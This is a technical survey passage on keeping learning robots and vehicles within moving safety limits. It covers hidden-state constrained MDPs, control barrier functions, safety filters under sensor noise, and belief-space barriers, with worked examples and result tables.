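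In most of these results, the excess is also an expected value. On strict days, the coin-tossing robot from the 2009 game has an expected excess of zero, but it takes the shortcut and breaks the limit on about half of them. Stradi and colleagues note that if they counted the actions taken, without letting episodes under the limit offset those over it, even the best policy's violation would grow in proportion to time.

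### Where the proofs need visible states

The bandit and convex methods have no states, so an action can't affect what is safe later. The four methods for full MDPs assume that the learner sees the state.

Their proofs depend on this when they add up estimation errors. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, who study a fixed limit, estimate the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a as N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a), the share of visits to (s, a) that led to s′. After n visits, the error is about 1/√n. Over N visits, these errors add up to

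1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N,

which is where the √T in such bounds comes from. If the state is hidden, the learner can't compute N(s, a), and this step fails.

In a changing environment, the learner also can't tell whether the environment has changed or only its own route. In the earlier corridor with two halves that look alike, the robot slips on 10% of moves in one half and never in the other. If it makes 80% of its moves in the slippery half during one block of episodes and 20% during the next, its slip rate falls from 8% to 2%, as if the floor had improved, even though only its route has changed.

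A learner could count windows of recent observations instead of states, as Zaccaria and colleagues do for a fixed limit. But cutting off the history introduces an error, computed earlier as 0.2 per episode for a ten-step window. Over a million episodes, that error could add 200,000 to the violation unless the learner trains with a stricter limit. When the transition probabilities change, the same window also corresponds to a different belief, so a proof would have to bound the change in belief.

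## How are moving limits enforced on physical systems with noisy sensors?

An online learner that discovers each new limit after an episode breaks some limits while learning. A vehicle can avoid this if it can measure an approaching obstacle and its designer knows how it responds to its controls. A barrier function can then restrict its motion at every moment so that it never reaches the obstacle. Sensor errors make this harder because the vehicle has to keep a margin to allow for them.

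### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state x, and the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the gap in metres. The designer also needs a model of the motion, usually of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control, f describes the motion without control, and g describes the effect of the control.

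Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the safe set if h never falls at the boundary, where h = 0. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, but then the robot could never approach the wall. The modern condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number. (More generally, αh can be any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) The gap may now shrink, but more and more slowly. If it starts at h(0), it is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero. With α = 1, a gap of 2 m is still at least 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three.

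### When the wall moves

If the limit moves, h depends on time as well as on the state, and its rate of change has an extra term:

∂h/∂t + ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh.

The term ∂h/∂t is the rate at which the gap would change if the robot stood still. For a wall that approaches at 0.5 m/s, it is −0.5. A robot that drives towards the wall at speed u changes the gap by a further −u per second, so the condition becomes −0.5 − u ≥ −αh, or

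u ≤ αh − 0.5.

With α = 1, the robot may advance at up to 1.5 m/s when the gap is 2 m. It must stop when the gap is 0.5 m, and when the gap is zero it must retreat at 0.5 m/s, the speed at which the wall advances. If the designer left out the wall's motion, the robot could drive at a speed of h. Starting from a gap of 2 m, it would slow down smoothly, but the wall would still hit it after 1.6 seconds.

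The robot therefore needs to know how fast the wall is moving. *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) obtains this speed directly from Doppler radar, which measures relative speed. If the robot knows only upper and lower limits on the speed, it can plan for the worst case, as in the robust condition that *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes. For a wall speed between 0.4 and 0.7 m/s, the robot assumes 0.7 m/s, and its top speed at 2 m drops to 1.3 m/s.

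Even when its timetable is known, a limit can tighten too fast for the system to keep up. In *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) call the general treatment of time-varying constraints an open problem. Most methods need an explicit model of the change or assume very strong controls, and even a small deviation from the model requires recomputing the barrier. Wiltz and Dimarogonas study limits of the form b(x) + λ(t) ≥ 0, where b is a fixed barrier and λ loosens it by an amount that changes over time.

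Suppose a robot is allowed up to λ metres past a fixed line, and when it is d metres past the line, it can return at a speed of at least αd. A robot at the edge of the permitted zone can then retreat fast enough to stay inside it, as long as λ shrinks no faster than αλ. With α = 0.5 per second, the zone can shrink at up to 1 m/s when λ is 2 m, but at only 0.1 m/s when λ is 0.2 m.

In this framework, a limit may loosen suddenly but not tighten suddenly. This suits the hospital robot's rule "never enter B before visiting A", because the barrier around B can vanish as soon as the robot has visited A. If a street closes at 8:00, however, the designer has to start shrinking the permitted zone well before then, because a robot 100 m from the end of the street with a top speed of 1 m/s needs 100 seconds to leave.

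### Subtracting the position error

Now suppose the robot's sensor measures the gap with an error of up to 0.3 m. The robot subtracts 0.3 m from every reading before it applies the condition.

| Measured gap | Top speed if the reading is exact | Top speed if it may be wrong by 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0 |
| 0.3 m | Retreat at 0.2 m/s | Retreat at 0.5 m/s |

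The true gap is never smaller than the corrected one, so a robot that obeys the last column also satisfies the condition for the true gap.

In more complicated systems, the error also affects the predicted motion. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a controller can keep the true state safe using only an estimate, even with limited control inputs. Its condition replaces h with h − ε, where ε is the error bound, and subtracts the rate at which ε grows. In the example, a bound that grows at 0.1 m/s has the same effect as a wall that approaches 0.1 m/s faster.

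A fixed margin is a problem when sensor quality varies. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that one common method can lead to violations because two of its settings don't adapt to the size of the estimation error. Once the error passes a certain level, a version that adapts them guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set than the intended safe one. Methods that check every state consistent with the estimate avoid this, but they tend to be overcautious and slow.

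### Correcting a learned controller

A barrier condition doesn't tell the robot where to go. A safety filter leaves that to another controller, which may come from reinforcement learning, and changes its action only when the condition requires it. If the controller proposes k(x), the filter solves

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond. At a gap of 2 m, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s alone and reduces 1.8 m/s to 1.5 m/s. If the robot can also move sideways and the controller proposes 1.8 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s to the left, the filter changes only the forward speed. The filter can make a small correction, whereas shields for discrete actions remove whole actions from a list.

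The filter also helps the robot recover from a disturbance. Suppose h is the distance to a line that moves ahead of the wall, and a gust pushes the robot 0.1 m past that line. The condition then requires the robot to retreat at 0.6 m/s or more, slightly faster than the line advances, so it gradually returns to the safe side. Ames and colleagues prove that, in general, the condition keeps the system in the safe set if it starts there and brings it back toward the set from nearby states.

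The program may have no solution if the controls are too weak. A robot that can reverse at only 0.3 m/s has no permitted speed once the gap is below 0.2 m, and the wall eventually hits it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests for linear systems that certify regions where the filter always has a solution and identify conflicts that tuning α cannot remove.

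### Building the barrier into the learner

A filter can make a learner safe without making it good at its task. Zhang, Peng and colleagues instead put the barrier inside the policy in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021), published in a journal in 2024 as *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning With Time-Varying Constraints*.

Their barrier B is a penalty that grows with the negative logarithm of the distance to the limit, so it rises steeply as the vehicle gets close. Adding B to the cost is a common approach, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the sudden jumps near a limit can make the learner's networks diverge. They therefore also use the slope of B in the policy:

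u = v + ρ∇B(v) + K∇B(x).

The term v is an ordinary learned control. The second term pushes the control away from its limits, and the third pushes the vehicle away from its state limits. The learner adjusts v, ρ and K together.

The method handles moving limits by using the model to simulate the next L steps before each update. It adds up the costs of those steps, including the penalties for the limits that will apply at each one. In the simulated driving task, L was ten and each step lasted 0.05 seconds, so each simulation covered the next half second.

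If an unknown disturbance of at most ε affects each step, the prediction error after j steps is at most ε(Lᶠʲ − 1)/(Lᶠ − 1), where Lᶠ measures how much the system can magnify the difference between two states in one step. Zhang and colleagues shrink the permitted region by this margin. With ε = 0.01 m, the margin after ten steps is 0.16 m if Lᶠ is 1.1, but 1.13 m if it is 1.5.

The guarantee assumes that the vehicle can measure its full state, that it has a model of its motion, and that from every safe state some action will keep it within the next step's limits. The paper's condition on how fast limits may change is too weak to ensure the last assumption, because it only requires every newly permitted state to be reachable from *some* previously permitted one. A 10 m corridor that shrinks to its middle metre in one step meets the condition, but a robot at the end can't reach the middle in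 time.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the first policy must be safe. In the theory, it need not be, because a smoother, finite penalty replaces the logarithm close to the limit. The implementation advice, however, requires it to be safe for the next L steps. A vehicle that learns on a real road should meet this stricter requirement. The proof that the networks converge covers only fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues reason that a changing limit is a series of fixed ones, but when an obstacle moves continuously, the limit is never fixed.

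They compared the method with standard safe learners in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks.

| Method | Random obstacles: collided, reached target | Obstacles in the way: collided, reached target |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 10%, 90% | 81.5%, 18.5% |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 9.5%, 90.5% | 80%, 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, no look-ahead when driving | 2.5%, 97.5% | 23%, 77% |
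| Zhang and colleagues, with look-ahead | 0%, 94.5% | 0%, 59.5% |

Looking ahead prevented all collisions, but about 40% of runs in the harder test then ended without reaching the target. The new method trained in 1.7 seconds on 5,000 samples, compared with several hours and 330,000 samples for the others. However, it had a model of the vehicle, which the others lacked. The obstacles were also stationary, so these results provide little evidence about moving limits.

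Tests on real vehicles included changing limits. A small wheeled robot had to follow a path at 0.7 m/s and overtake another robot moving along it at 0.3 m/s. Its policy, learned in advance, succeeded in all the scenarios. Two controllers that re-optimised the route at every step sometimes stayed stuck behind the slower robot. They needed about 140 milliseconds per decision, more than the 100 available, while the learned policy needed 0.04 milliseconds. An electric car also learned while driving and steered around obstacles as its permitted lane narrowed.

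In both cases, the vehicles got accurate positions from satellite and inertial sensors. The slower robot sent its position and speed over Wi-Fi, and the car knew in advance where the obstacles were. The problem is harder for a vehicle that has to find obstacles with its own camera.

### Barriers on beliefs

If the state is hidden, the designer can define the barrier on the belief instead. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, used such barriers to verify that the probability of being in an unsafe state always stays below a limit, as in the belief rule G (b(unsafe) < 0.1). Their method checks a known model, either for one policy or for every possible sequence of actions, but doesn't choose the actions.

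Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, turned the idea into a filter. Their robot uses a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that describes the belief by a mean and a variance, as a normal distribution. The error then has no fixed bound, so the margin depends on the tolerated risk. If the estimated gap is ĥ, its standard deviation is σ and the tolerated risk is δ, the barrier is

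h_b = ĥ − z·σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1%, z is 2.33. With an estimated gap of 2 m and σ = 0.3 m, the margin is 0.70 m, and the robot facing the moving wall may drive at 0.80 m/s if σ stays constant. (The paper's one-dimensional example adds the margin instead of subtracting it, which would let a drone aim past the wall, but the general formula is correct.)

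Between sensor readings, the belief changes predictably, and the filter can keep h_b from becoming negative. A new reading makes the belief jump. In the paper's example, the belief variance is 0.3, the sensor noise variance is 0.1, and the tolerated risk is 1%. If the belief is exactly at its limit, 9% of readings push it past the limit. The filter then brings the belief back, but until it does, the robot's risk, given the readings so far, is above 1%.

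An extra margin makes such jumps rarer. In the example, adding 0.47 m to the original 1.27 m margin reduces the chance of leaving the safe set from 9% to 1%. That 1% applies to each reading, and the guarantee holds at each moment separately, not over the whole run.

In 100 simulations, a robot had to pass a round obstacle. It collided once using the filter without the extra margin and never using the filter with it. Under each of two other methods, the robot collided three times. One of these methods, which plans several steps ahead, got the robot to the goal in 3.35 seconds on average, compared with 4.16 for the filter with the margin, but it took 0.35 seconds to make each decision, compared with 0.0017.

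A real drone then flew 20 times through a corridor in which the sensor's noise and update rate changed. It never collided, but a filter that treated the mean position estimate as the true position did not keep it safe. In another test, a fan blew on the drone, its sensors measured only its velocity, and a human pilot tried to steer it out of a box. The filter kept the drone closer to the centre as uncertainty about its position grew, and the drone never left the box.

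### From each moment to the whole run

Earlier work had already extended the filter to beliefs that don't follow a normal distribution. In March 2026, Vahs and colleagues added a guarantee for whole runs. Their robot represents its belief as thousands of particles, each a possible state, and records each particle's smallest safety value since the last reading. The filter looks for a single action that satisfies the barrier condition for nearly all particles. With 8,000 particles and a tolerated risk of 1% per interval, the action must satisfy the condition for the 7,921 particles with the highest recorded values, and the filter can leave out the other 79. Conformal prediction converts this count into a probability that the true state is safe.

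The argument requires the particles to be independent samples from the correct belief, which is only approximately true. The filter also has to find a suitable action at every moment, and one may not exist. For example, if a robot might be next to either of two walls that are closing in, moving away from one brings it closer to the other.

The guarantee for the whole run also assumes that a sensor reading never makes a safe belief unsafe. In the 2023 example, up to 9% of readings did. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw this in their tests, but the assumption is doubtful whenever the belief is close to its limit.

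Reinforcement learning has a limited role here. In a simulator, a learner learns which movements help the robot work out where it is. A simple controller steers towards the goal, the learned function ensures the robot gathers enough information on the way, and the filter corrects the result. If the function is badly trained, the robot can get lost, but the filter still works. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe and did both. In the first task, the robot gets the best measurements right next to the unsafe area, and in the second, it measures only its distance to an antenna.

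| Controller | First task: goal, safe, both | Antenna task: goal, safe, both |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-search planner with short time steps | 66%, 79%, 56% | 0%, 99%, 0% |
| Goal controller and filter | 51%, 100%, 51% | 5%, 98%, 5% |
| Goal controller and learned function | 100%, 3%, 3% | 97%, 41%, 40% |
| All three parts | 99%, 100%, 99% | 95%, 98%, 95% |

Without the filter the robot was rarely safe, and without the learned function it often failed to reach the goal.

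The measured safety is much better than the proven safety. In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. The designers had to accept a 10% risk per interval, because otherwise the robot would not have moved. Ten seconds at five readings per second gives 50 intervals, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of a safe run. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. A real robot floating on air bearings also found its way to a goal by bumping into walls, with the filter running 50 times per second.

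In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) get a guarantee for the whole run without combining the risks of many intervals. They record the estimation error in 500 test runs and keep only the largest error from each. They use the 476th smallest of these 500 values, 0.0742, as the error radius. If the next run is like the test runs, there is at least a 95% probability that its error stays within this radius at every sampling time. The method then enlarges each obstacle to allow for the error.

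It also deals with weak controls. Before the robot starts, a computer calculates the smallest safety margin that would occur during the run under the best possible control and the worst disturbance within the assumed bounds, and this value becomes the barrier. Because the calculation includes the limits on the controls, the filter has a solution wherever the value is positive and smooth. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the simulated test had only four.

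In that test, a robot passed between round obstacles in five-second runs. Jahanshahi and Chen report that it was safe more often than the required 95%, but give no exact rate. The 500 test runs used random disturbances. The estimator never corrects its velocity estimate from measurements, so a steady wind at the maximum permitted strength, 0.1, would produce a velocity error of 0.5 after five seconds, almost seven times the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover such a run, because it differs from the runs used to set the radius.

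Observations can also be used to update a safety prediction instead of an action. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) computes an upper bound p on the probability of seeing the observations so far and later becoming unsafe, and a lower bound q on the probability of seeing those observations at all. Given those observations, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − p/q. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.2, that probability is at least 95%. After an unusual series of observations, q may be no larger than p, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee. The method monitors a fixed policy and leaves intervention to an operator.

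### What the designer has to know

All these methods need a model of the motion before the robot starts, and most need a good description of the sensor errors too.

| Method | Known beforehand | Learned or estimated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Motion, current state, coming limits, bound on disturbances | The policy |
| Vahs and colleagues (2023) | Motion, size of the motion and sensor noise | Nothing |
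| Vahs and colleagues (2026) | Motion, sensor model, map | How to gather information |
| Jahanshahi and Chen | Motion, estimator, bounds on noise, runs with the true state recorded | The error radius |
| Feng and colleagues | Motion, policy, distribution of disturbances | Nothing |

The table includes a method that learns a policy when the state is visible and one that learns how to gather information when the state is hidden. None learns an unknown motion model or sensor model while guaranteeing safety under hidden state. Jahanshahi and Chen's method is also awkward to use with a policy that keeps learning, because a new policy can change the estimation errors, and the designer then has to repeat the test runs.

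The experiments with hidden states also used stationary unsafe areas. Jahanshahi and Chen's barrier changes over time because less of the run remains and the error margin grows between sampling times, not because the obstacles move. Wiltz and Dimarogonas warn that a time-varying barrier doesn't necessarily mean a time-varying limit. To handle the approaching wall, a designer could add its position and speed to the hidden state. Suppose the wall moves at a constant speed, which the robot estimates as 0.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If the errors are independent, after three seconds without a reading the standard deviation of the gap grows from 0.3 m to about 0.42 m, and the margin for a 1% risk grows from 0.70 m to 0.99 m. If the wall can speed up, the designer also needs to know by how much.
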